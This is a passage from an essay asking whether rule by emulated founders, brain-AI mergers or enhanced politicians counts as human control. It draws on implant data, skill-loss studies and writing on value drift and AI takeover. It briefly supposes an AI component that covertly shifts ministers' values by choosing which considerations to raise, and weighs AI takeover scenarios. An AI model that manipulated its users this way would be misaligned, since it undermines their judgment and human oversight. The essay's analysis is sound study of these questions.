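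Shulman's arrangement prevents that. If the copies in command restart every officer from the same saved state, and an officer who objects to an order is gone by the evening, disagreement has no time to develop. Rule by the founder's copies would then amount to a human takeover by one person, with a better-disciplined army than any dictator has had. The test is whether a copy can refuse an order and still hold her post a week later.

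## Decision-making in humans joined to AI systems

The ministers with implants pass all the tests so far. They belong to *Homo sapiens*, they are the same people who took office, and their minds come from human parents. Yet when one minister's link failed, he couldn't explain a treaty he had approved hours earlier. Any reason to worry about that government lies in how its decisions are made.

On the decision-making criterion, control is human if human thinking determines what happens. An AI system can do nearly all the work behind a decision without determining the outcome. An engineering program may run a million calculations for a bridge, but the town council still decides whether to build it. A person can also sign every document without deciding anything, as when a king signs whatever decrees his courtiers write.

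### Three ways to join a person to an AI

People use "merging" for arrangements that have little in common:

- A communication implant turns brain signals into text or movement. The minister thinks of a sentence and her computer types it. Software has to translate the signals, but she composed the sentence, just as she would have at a keyboard.
- A constant adviser comments on every decision of the day, perhaps through an earpiece. The minister hears a recommendation as a recommendation and can turn it down.
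- An AI component does part of the person's thinking. The cabinet's implants work this way. A conclusion reaches the minister as his own thought, so there is no recommendation for him to turn down.

The amount of surgery doesn't determine whether the person or the AI makes the decisions. An implant deep in the brain might only let its user type, while an AI heard through an earpiece might end up doing all of its wearer's thinking.

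To show how an adviser's role can grow, Yampolskiy uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because exercise would be good for him. The passenger's wish still determines the destination under aligned control, although the software has to work out what he wants, whereas under delegated control the software decides for him.

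### Whose thoughts they are

One reply to worries about the cabinet is that the implant's conclusions are the minister's own. Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they hold that thinking can happen partly outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the mind and about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for a player, most people would call the implant's work part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside her skull. Their rule, now known as the parity principle, is that any part of the world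 doing a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head is part of the thinking.

They extend this to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. They name four features that make his case clear:

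1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

A minister with a constant AI adviser could have the first three features that Clark and Chalmers identify in extended beliefs. She consults it before nearly every decision, it answers at once, and she follows its advice without checking. She lacks the fourth, past conscious endorsement, because the adviser composes new answers that she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers think this feature may not be necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If so, the adviser's conclusions are her beliefs, and she has become a larger thinker that includes the software.

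This is little comfort to the people she governs. She best meets the third condition when she stops questioning the adviser, so its output counts most clearly as hers when she contributes least to it. Otto wrote his own notebook, but a company builds the adviser and can update it overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. If he would, whoever controls the updates could change the beliefs of an entire cabinet, and perhaps its members' values.

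Some critics reverse the parity principle. They argue that if a process in a data centre isn't thinking, moving it into someone's skull shouldn't make it thinking, and that the Tetris example can't settle which way to reason. The dispute matters less for control than it seems. Suppose the minister's mind does extend into the data centre and the extended person approved the treaty. Part of that person is AI that isn't derived from a human, so the treaty could be her decision without being the result of *human* thinking. To find out whether human thinking produced it, someone has to look at what each part contributed.

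### The case for merging

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set out the best-known case for merging with AI in a 2017 essay called "The Merge". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article, quotes its main steps. Altman expects conflict whenever two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can. Humans and a superintelligent AI would be two such species. If they merged they would be "one team", so he calls merging "probably our best-case scenario". He says merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a merger. It is closer to having a constant adviser, and the difference matters because friends can still want different things.

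Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. *The Merge*, Vance's account based on eight years of visits to the company, reports Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. The company argues that people think quickly but type and talk slowly, so a faster connection to computers would let them keep up with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of merging, expects that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and that the non-biological part of their intelligence will eventually do most of their thinking.

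Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for merging with AI because the alternatives seem unworkable. Strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, so its author expects people to take the risk instead. He finds it hard to see how humans could then keep their grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

These arguments all assume that joining a person to an AI system would also join their interests, but electrodes alone would not do that. If the AI system's goals differed from the person's, the conflict Altman fears would continue within the merged person, where it would be harder for anyone else to see. The argument is also about keeping humans relevant, which may not be enough. If the non-biological part does most of the thinking, as Kurzweil forecasts, the human part could be indispensable to the merged person's sense of who she is and still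 decide very little.

Merging with AI is also not certain to happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes advocates for describing it both as a test that humanity must pass and as humanity's fate. Nobody would need to invest in merging if it were inevitable.

### Ten bits a second

How much could a faster connection help? The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed human performance at many tasks and found that people typically get information out at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed doesn't.

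A fast typist produces about 10 bits of information a second. At 120 words a minute, she hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. By the same measure, a language model writing 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial system, produces about 400 bits a second, because a token is a fragment of text about four letters long. One such model could write as much in 12 minutes as she could in an eight-hour day. A government running ten thousand copies would produce 400,000 times as much as she does.

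Much of what a language model writes is also predictable from the request it received, so 400 bits is a generous estimate of what it adds. But even if only a tenth of that were new, one copy would still add information four times as fast as she does.

Yampolskiy's objection to merging follows from this gap. The human would be the slowest part of the merged system, and so a bottleneck that there is reason to bypass. If one merged official waits for his own brain to consider each decision and a rival lets the AI component act alone, the rival gets more done. Humans could therefore stop making decisions without anyone choosing that outcome. The same competition would drive Bostrom's uploads to outsource their mental functions one at a time. Yampolskiy's objection about a different species is separate and concerns biology.

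Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* that implants would do much for healthy people. Surgery carries risks of infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, and a healthy person can already get most of the benefit by looking at a screen. The eye takes in roughly ten million bits a second, so the limit is the brain's ability to make sense of the information, which an implant wouldn't improve. He also expected thoughts to be hard to transfer from one brain to another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

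Jiang reaches a similar conclusion about output. An implant with more electrodes can read more neural activity, but the person means to express only some of it. The rest may include candidate words she doesn't choose, or actions she begins to prepare and then cancels. She still has to select and confirm what to express, and she may do that no faster than before. Jiang repeats Zheng and Meister's half-serious remark that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels may be about as fast as making a phone call.

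If this is right, any speed beyond the person's own rate of choosing has to come from the software's guesses about what she would choose. A communication implant would then gradually turn into an AI component, first finishing her words, then her sentences, and eventually answering letters she hadn't read. Jiang doesn't claim to have proved that the limit is permanent. All the measurements come from people using natural bodies, and the brain might form plans faster than hands and mouths can express them, though nobody has found such a faster stream yet.

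A low rate of output need not prevent someone from ruling, though. At ten bits per second, a person could in principle pick one of 1,024 options in one second and one of $2^{100}$ in ten. Choosing a goal for a country takes very little bandwidth, but checking whether ten thousand AI systems are pursuing it takes a great deal. Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires both, so human slowness threatens people's ability to supervise AI systems more than their ability to choose goals.

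### Brain implants in 2026

Existing implants only help people to communicate and move. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024, according to Vance, a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex. The electrodes pick up the signals his brain produces when he tries to move, and software turns them into cursor movements. Before the operation, he had used a stick held in his mouth.

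By the end of January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications. Trials were open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no health authority had approved the device for sale. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain had pulled back after the operation. After the company changed its methods, 18 of the next 20 participants had better signals than his. Neuralink said that no participant had had a serious adverse event caused by the device, but no outside body had confirmed this. In July 2026 the company released a video of a participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company, treats the video as evidence that the technique works, but not that it is a medical product yet.

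The table compares speeds only roughly, because the text rates assume one bit per letter and the cursor rates come from a different kind of test.

| Who or what | Rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8–10 |
| Several Neuralink participants, moving a cursor | 8–10 |
| The participant Nick, moving a cursor in his first week | More than 10 |
| Neuralink participants typing up to 40 words a minute | About 3 |
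| Fast typist at 120 words a minute | About 10 |
| Language model writing 100 tokens a second | About 400 |

Reaching the speed of an ordinary mouse is a great achievement for someone who had to work a computer with his mouth, but it is not evidence that an implant can make a healthy person faster. So far the best results cluster around the rate that Zheng and Meister found in other people. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* covers a company post of 1 October 2026 claiming a new performance record, but the article gives no figure.

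Synchron, one of Neuralink's competitors, threads its electrodes through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, and it implanted ten people in its first two trials. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI led an investment in Altman's own startup, Merge Labs, in January 2026, and treats Altman's predictions as a sales pitch. Merge Labs hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of pushing electrodes into brain tissue. It is a long way from a device that patients could use, and further from one that could think for a minister, so a ruler who wanted to hand her thinking over to an AI system in 2026 would do it with a phone.

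### Swapping the human, then the AI

Clark and Chalmers remark in passing that if we keep what is inside the head the same and change what is outside, behaviour may change completely. Applying this in both directions gives a rough test of whether the human or the AI system settles a joined person's decisions. We can count how many decisions change when the human is replaced and the AI system is kept, and how many change when the original human is kept and the AI system is replaced with another of similar ability.

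Suppose a trade minister decides 1,000 matters in a year with the help of an AI system. Examiners keep all the information that she and the system had, then rerun each decision with one of them replaced. Replacing the minister with another experienced politician changes 15 decisions, while replacing her AI system with one from a different company changes 600.

Some decisions would change if the examiners replaced nothing, since people and AI systems don't always give the same answer twice. If $N$ is the number of decisions, $c_H$ the number that change with a new human, $c_A$ the number that change with a new AI system and $c_0$ the number that change in a plain rerun, then the influence of each part is:

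$$I_H = \frac{c_H - c_0}{N} \qquad I_A = \frac{c_A - c_0}{N}$$

With ten changes in a plain rerun, the minister's influence is 5 in 1,000 and the AI system's is 590 in 1,000, so she seems to approve the system's decisions automatically.

But suppose that one of the 15 decisions was her choice, in January, to aim for cheap food rather than protection for farmers. The examiners replayed each file as it stood at the time, so every file after January already reflected that choice. If they instead rerun the whole year and let the new politician's January decision affect the later files, 700 decisions might come out differently. Many of the 600 decisions that changed when the AI system was replaced may only have been about which port inspects a shipment or how to word a refusal. A plain count would hide the fact that one choice of goal can outweigh hundreds of other decisions.

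The examiners would also have to rerun the year with the other AI system. Perhaps the minister chose cheap food because her AI system had presented it as the only responsible option, and with a different one she would have chosen the farmers. The 700 decisions would then depend on both the minister and the AI system. Their shares needn't add up to one, because a decision that needed both would change if either were replaced.

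The result also depends on which replacements are used. A politician from the minister's own faction would probably agree with her about most things, so using one would understate her importance. Replacing an AI system with one trained on much the same text might understate the system's importance in the same way. The fairest replacement for each is chosen at random from the people or systems that could realistically have had the job.

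Chess gives an extreme case. A commenter on the essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* observes that if Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, copied the moves of the chess program Stockfish, he would win more games but would be playing less chess. A beginner who copied Stockfish just as faithfully would make the same moves.

Neuralink has in effect carried out part of the test. Its October post describes training a model on one participant's brain signals, then moving it to another participant while keeping 99% of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fixed. The model worked better for the second participant than their existing decoder, meaning that it was better at moving the cursor where they wanted. The same software served two people with different intentions, as a communication implant should. Nobody could do this with a fully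 merged minister whose brain and AI component had adapted to each other for years, and that alone would make an adviser easier for outsiders to check than an implant.

### An earring that is always right

A short story shows a flaw in the test. In Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), an earring whispers advice to its wearer. It always begins by telling her that she would be better off taking it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on important decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and finally on which muscles to contract, until she follows it automatically. Its only aim is her happiness, and its advice is always better than what she would have come up with. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it, and most ended up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. When priests prepared their bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex,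 which does most of our reasoning, had wasted away.

Replacing the earring's wearer would change nearly every decision, because the earring would advise a shy botanist quite differently from an ambitious soldier. By the swap test, then, the wearer settles almost everything, even though she has not had a thought of her own for years. The test detects whether decisions depend on a person, and they can depend on what she wants while the earring does all the thinking about how to get it. The earring's wearers get the future they would like, which matters for human values, but they fail the decision-making criterion.

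The essay on the earring disputes the usual gloomy reading. Its author argues that if the wearer's neocortex has gone but she still loves her family and pursues her own goals, the information that makes her who she is must be somewhere, and the earring is the only candidate. She may have moved into it, much as a person might be gradually uploaded to a computer. He compares the earring with the stimulants he takes for attention deficit disorder, which help him do what he already wanted to do. He reads the first whisper as a request for informed consent. He also notes that people already delegate most of their muscle movements to parts of the brain they are not aware of.

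A commenter replies that an emulation makes the decisions you would have made, while the earring makes better ones. That seems right, and it distinguishes the earring from the founder's upload. The earring may contain a very good model of its wearer, as a biographer might, and use it to work out what will please her without thinking as she would. If the essay is right about identity, a ruler wearing the earring could count as having survived, but it would still be doubtful whether her own thinking decided anything.

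Examiners could also catch this by occasionally giving the person a bad recommendation and seeing whether she notices. A minister who weighs advice will reject some of the bad recommendations, but a wearer in the last stage would carry out all of them because she has nothing left to check them with.

### Evidence on reliance and lost skills

Whether real people are heading that way depends partly on whether they lose skills when AI systems do the work, which researchers have begun to measure. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them on an exam after the chatbot was taken away. A second chatbot, which gave teacher-designed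 hints and withheld the answers, improved practice even more and caused almost none of the harm.

Professionals can lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients might explain some of the fall.

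In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code.

These studies cover a few hours to a few months and test narrow skills. None shows that people stop choosing their own goals. They do matter for supervision, because a doctor who misses more growths without the software is also less able to tell when the software has missed one. In all the fields studied, the people who relied on AI would have become worse at catching planted errors in the work where they relied on it most. The results for the hint-giving chatbot and the programmers who asked questions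 suggest that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI. Governments could require officials to use it in these ways, although ministers in a hurry, like students, will often prefer to be given the answer.

### Minds that fuse

The worry about the cabinet was that software would do the ministers' thinking for them. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers a closer connection between people and machines, which could also fuse people with one another. It proposes an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works by the same rules as the cortex and takes part in its activity.

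Sotala and Valpola use a theory of attention called biased competition to explain how an exocortex would become part of a mind. Each area of the cortex can represent several things at once, and these compete. Support from neighbouring areas decides which one wins, so the areas tend to settle on the same object, which is what we attend to. An exocortex would belong to the mind if it had enough connections with the brain for each to affect which representation wins in the other. The two would have to learn what each other's signals mean, which might take months or years. After that, Sotala and Valpola expect, having an exocortex do part of one's thinking "would not feel like anything in particular". People already don't notice when a memory moves from one part of the brain to another.

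A minister whose brain was joined to an AI could not tell by introspection how much of his thinking came from his brain. Much depends on what the exocortex, the artificial part, contains at the start. Sotala and Valpola imagine one that begins more or less empty, learns from the brain beside it and takes over as the brain ages. That resembles gradual uploading, and most of the exocortex's contents would come from the person. An exocortex already trained on a large body of other people's writing would have its own habits of thought. If it tipped a decision, it would in effect override the brain's own inclinations without the person noticing any disagreement.

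Connecting two people's exocortices, or their brains directly, could produce one mind with the memories of both. Cutting the bundle of fibres between the two halves of a brain can produce two separate streams of attention, and Sotala and Valpola think that joining two brains would do the reverse. The bundle has 200 to 250 million fibres, so they estimate that fusion would need at least millions of connections. A device from 2006 had 96 electrodes and Neuralink's has 1,024, about ten times as many after 18 years. At that pace, implants would reach a million in the 2070s, but this projection rests on only two devices, and far more money is now going into the field.

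Sotala and Valpola's account of why rulers might want to fuse resembles Altman's "one team", but they explain how it might work. Two minds with different aims could merge and keep both sets of preferences, forming an alliance that neither could betray because they would be a single mind. Someone who wanted to protect Finland's economy might merge with someone who wanted to protect Sweden's, since the two aims rarely clash. They also warn that two communists might fuse and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or that an enemy might build a mind with a hidden flaw and offer it as a partner. The danger of a hidden flaw is at least as great with an AI component, since its makers would know far more about it than the minister who accepted it.

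Two people who fused into one mind would still meet the decision-making criterion, because all the thinking would be human even if nobody could say which of them did it. But fusion reduces the number of rulers. If all twenty members of a cabinet fused, one mind would govern. If they stayed separate but shared one AI component, replacing that component might change all twenty votes at once, and the cabinet would then behave like a single ruler while still looking like a committee.

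Sotala and Valpola expect competition to favour minds that are willing to merge. They compare such minds to bacteria, which pick up useful genes from one another without keeping a strict genetic identity. A mind that took in any useful memory or skill would outperform one that tried to preserve its identity, and if such minds were software, employers would copy the more successful ones. Eventually, most of the powerful minds might not care which of their thoughts had begun in a human brain. Unmodified citizens who did care would need outside records of what each part of a ruling mind had contributed, because the rulers could no longer tell them and would see little point in finding out.

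## Continuity of human values

The earring's wearers had stopped thinking for themselves, but they still got lives they would have chosen. Some people would accept that from a government. On the values criterion, control is human if the rulers pursue what humans care about, however they reach their decisions. A human body or ancestor then matters only as evidence of what a ruler wants.

Most people who would rather have human rulers than AI rulers probably rely on this criterion, even if they talk about species or ancestry.

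### The argument for preferring human control

Their reasoning goes something like this:

1. A good future depends on human values guiding it.
2. Human rulers carry those values.
3. So human control is better than AI control.

The conclusion needs the further premise that AI rulers would not carry human values, or would carry them less reliably. The opening premise also makes human values necessary for a good future, but not sufficient. Carlsmith mentions Stalin in *An even deeper atheism* as a human whom nobody should want in charge of everything.

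Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gives the best-known defence of the view that human values are necessary. He thinks that a future whose goals don't inherit human morality in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". His examples, which Carlsmith collects, each remove one thing that people care about. Without boredom, a civilisation might replay one perfect experience for ever. Without a wish for contact with reality, it might put everybody in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, it might build a busy, successful world with nobody to enjoy it.

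The idea behind these examples is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Let $U$ be how good an option really is and $V$ how good the ruler takes it to be. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assume that they follow a joint bell curve, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The average true value of an option that the ruler scores at $v$ is then:

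$$E[U \mid V = v] = \rho v$$

Suppose a ruler picks the best of a million options by his own values, and the scores he gives them are normally distributed. His top choice will score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If his scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the options' true value, that choice's true value averages about 4.4, so he loses a tenth of the possible gain, which is hardly a catastrophe. For the loss to be catastrophic, as Yudkowsky argues, the correlation itself must collapse among options far from any familiar case. The top-scoring option would then be no better, on average, than one picked at random, and nearly all random arrangements of matter are worthless.

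Carlsmith says that defenders of the idea must say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites a reply from Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk. She says human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet programs that learn to draw faces rarely leave out the nose.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, small errors in values do the most damage when a ruler can pursue one goal without compromise. The copies from Leeds command the armies and run the largest firms, so they could rebuild the world around whatever the founder wanted most. The enhanced politicians face elections, so they have to give other people some of what those people want. The merged cabinet falls in between, depending on how many of its members share one AI component.

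### Four ways of having the same values

It is less clear what it would mean for a ruler to "carry" human values. People who want those values to last could mean any of four things:

- Fixed values: the rulers want what people want now.
- A chain: the rulers' values come from present ones through a series of changes, each of them small.
- Endorsed change: the rulers' values differ from present ones only in ways that the earlier people would approve of after careful reflection.
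- A shared end point: the rulers and present people would arrive at the same values if both reflected for long enough.

Suppose the founder had an ancestor who traded wool in Leeds in 1800 and believed that only men of property should vote. The family's values have changed since then, and most people now are glad of it. But a chain of generations connects him to the founder, and each agreed with its parents about nearly everything. Whether he would have endorsed the change depends on how he would have responded after hearing every argument for a wider vote patiently and in good faith. He and the founder might also share an end point that neither has reached, a view of politics that would surprise them both.

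The chain is much the easiest of these to satisfy, and it can lose everything it started with. If each step keeps 99% of the original values that were left, the share remaining after $n$ steps is:

$$s_n = 0.99^n$$

After 100 steps 37% remain, and after 300 steps only 5%. Nobody along the way lives through a revolution. (A chain of this kind is enough for Parfit's psychological continuity, so a ruler could survive as the same person while losing nearly everything she once wanted.)

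The calculation assumes that losses fall evenly on all values and that no lost value returns. Both assumptions may be wrong. Perhaps a fifth of what people value is fashion and doctrine, which change quickly, while the rest hardly changes. Each step could then still keep at least 99% of values, but the final result would be very different.

| What happens at each step | Left after 100 steps | Left after 300 steps |
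|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the remaining values survive | 90% | 74% |
| 99% survive | 37% | 5% |
| 95% survive | 0.6% | Almost nothing |
| 5% of a changeable fifth disappears, and nothing else | 80% | 80% |

The last row may be closest to human history so far. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, notes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, though they also loved friendship, stories, games and food. Those pleasures survived the intellectual progress that ended their stated morality. If a stable core of this kind exists, the question is whether altered rulers would keep it.

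### How altered rulers could come to want other things

Much of what has stayed constant in human values seems to depend on having a body. People get hungry, tired, lonely and old, and many of the things they value are ways of dealing with that. An emulation would have these drives only if its engineers reproduced them, and it might be able to weaken them. The founder's emulation could switch off tiredness to finish some urgent work, find that she didn't miss it, and leave it off. A year later she might wonder why her staff want weekends. It is hard to call this tampering, because she chose each setting herself, but she didn't choose to stop caring about rest.

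Faster running speeds would make this worse. If each step in the chain is thirty years of experience, a biological dynasty would need three thousand years to take a hundred steps, while an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would need three. Its ties to unmodified people would also be strained, because a half-hour lunch with an old friend would last three weeks for the emulation. It would naturally spend its life with other emulations. Selection among copies would also favour those whose wants suit employers.

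However, an evolved brain is hard to rewrite by accident, and a faithful copy of one would include whatever evolution built in. Nobody knows how much of that would keep working in a mind without hormones, digestion or sex.

Enhanced people would still have bodies, childhoods and parents, so the bodily core of their values would probably stay in place. Their values might still change because they could follow arguments further. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison between moral theories and the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Any line will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then the lines split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, the main moral theories agree in ordinary cases that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that, followed to the end, one theory fills the universe with rats on heroin,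 while another has everybody singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

People of ordinary ability rarely follow an argument all the way to its conclusion, partly because they lose track of it or decide that the conclusion is silly. Enhanced politicians might follow arguments much further. They might also be better at noticing where an argument went wrong, so greater ability could make them either stranger or more sensible than the rest of us. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects genetically engineered people to work largely within existing institutions, since being cleverer than others is not in itself a reason to overthrow a government. But they could obey every law and still want a future that nobody else would recognise as good.

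In a merger, the danger is that the AI component could persuade the human without openly arguing. It could bring some considerations to the minister's mind before others, supply a vivid example for one side, and fail to raise a doubt. After a few thousand decisions, he might sincerely care more about exports and less about farmers. Human advisers do this too, but they compete with one another, and the minister can hear them doing it. One update could also shift the values of the whole cabinet at once, whereas human values have usually changed unevenly across generations and with much disagreement.

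The merged ministers are also the hardest to assess by endorsed change, which asks whether a person would approve of a change on reflection. A merged minister reflects with the help of the component that changed him, so his approval is weak evidence. If an enhanced politician changes her mind after reading a book, other people can at least read the same book and judge whether it supports her new view.

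### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, rather than simply on what they want at the moment. In the version described in the forum LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI predicts what we would wish for if we knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and had spent longer growing up together, then keeps only the wishes on which people converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes only people who already exist, and suggests that nearly everyone might agree about not wanting to be turned into paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal that a powerful machine might pursue to the limit.

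This proposal combines endorsed change with a shared end point, and it has odd results when applied to rulers. An AI that followed it faithfully would run the world by human values even though no human held office. Its rule would meet the values criterion but still count as an AI takeover on Carlsmith's early definition.

The emulated founder comes close to being the extrapolated person Yudkowsky describes, since she thinks faster than she did and has had time to read everything. But his conditions also include growing up further together, and they require wishes to converge across humanity. Her reflection started from one woman's character, and she had only her own copies for company. The enhanced politicians come slightly closer to meeting these conditions, because there are many of them and they still have to argue with one another.

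Yudkowsky dated his account May 2004 and joked that it wouldn't be obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. According to a note in the text, the insight took two days. People's considered views do change like this, which makes it hard to say when reflection has finished.

### Human beings who would not agree

Carlsmith asks why anyone should expect extrapolated human beings to agree, and applies to them an argument that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make about AI. Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts without a clear goal, and that what they end up wanting will depend on small details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its goals. A bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing comparable happens to someone who wants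 the wrong things. An AI that reflects on its values could therefore settle on any of a great many sets of values.

Carlsmith points out that human minds are also makeshift, and that contact with reality doesn't correct their goals either. If no moral facts exist for reflection to discover, people who start from slightly different places could end up far apart. Some of his friends would happily accept pleasant illusions, or a single experience repeated forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would destroy nearly all value if they ruled the universe. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who mainly want suffering to end, read the same blogs and think in much the same style. But given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even the classical utilitarians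 might disagree about which exact state of mind counts as perfect happiness.

Much of what people want is also for themselves and those close to them. Bob wants good things for Bob, Sally wants good things for Sally, and this could remain true however long they reflect.

If small differences in values are fatal, the only safe dictator would be oneself at this very moment. Even one's later self would be unsafe, since reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change a person's values slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he argues that anyone who trusts people but not AI needs some further reason. Evidence that human values converge on reflection might be such a reason, but he calls that convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

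A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offers a different objection. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad, since it adds people who don't share our values and reduces each person's share of power. The commenter doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. That seems right as long as the newcomers trade and obey the law, and he grants that warlike AIs who united against humans would be different.

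Carlsmith argues that human societies don't depend on shared values, which people have never had, because checks and balances and force keep anyone from gaining godlike power. He adds that having many rulers isn't enough either. A world divided between a machine that wants staples and another that wants drawing pins has no dictator, but it may have nothing else of value. Some of the power, though not all of it, has to be held by those who care about good things.

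This weakens the premise that human rulers carry human values, but less so when the rulers disagree with one another. Twenty enhanced ministers with differing views would hold a range of human values between them, while a billion copies of the founder would hold only hers, which could end up far from anyone else's if Carlsmith is right.

### Descendants have always changed

According to Carlsmith, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other" and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. They distrust AI with power because its values would be too different from ours. Hanson replies that future humans will also have very different values if nobody interferes.

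The table shows why this reply is awkward. If human values drift by 1% a step, unmodified human beings would lose nearly as much of their original values as emulations would, only more slowly. It is then fairer to compare an AI ruler with whoever would otherwise be ruling in three thousand years than with people like us. Our merchant of 1800 would likewise have seen us as strangers who had taken over his world.

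One reply to Hanson is that most past change was at least partly endorsed, because people argued about slavery or the vote and some of them changed their minds. That is true of much of history, but not of the changes that came with new machines, conquest or the deaths of people who would never have agreed. The other reply is that the stable core of human values has survived all these changes. Friendship and music survived the Industrial Revolution, but they might not survive a change of rulers from people to AI systems that had never wanted either.

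The second reply gives up the idea that human rulers have human values simply because they are human. Instead, they have them as long as the core lasts. That could be a very long time for enhanced people, who keep their bodies, but might be a few years for emulations with adjustable drives.

### Whether an AI would be further away

The argument still needs AI rulers to have worse values than human ones, and two writers have examined that directly.

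Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked which AI systems we should be happy to see inherit the universe even if we fail to make them do what people want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned future. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value people would lose by failing to align it. He said more thought could bring that figure down to zero or above 90%.

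Christiano warns against letting sympathy decide the question. He observes that people like to compare AI to their children, when they could as easily compare it to the corporations they create and picture an automated PepsiCo spreading between the stars. He also distinguishes caring about an AI's welfare from being content with whatever it decides to do. The founder's copies illustrate both points, since they come from both a human mind and a company, and they could deserve decent treatment even if they should not govern.

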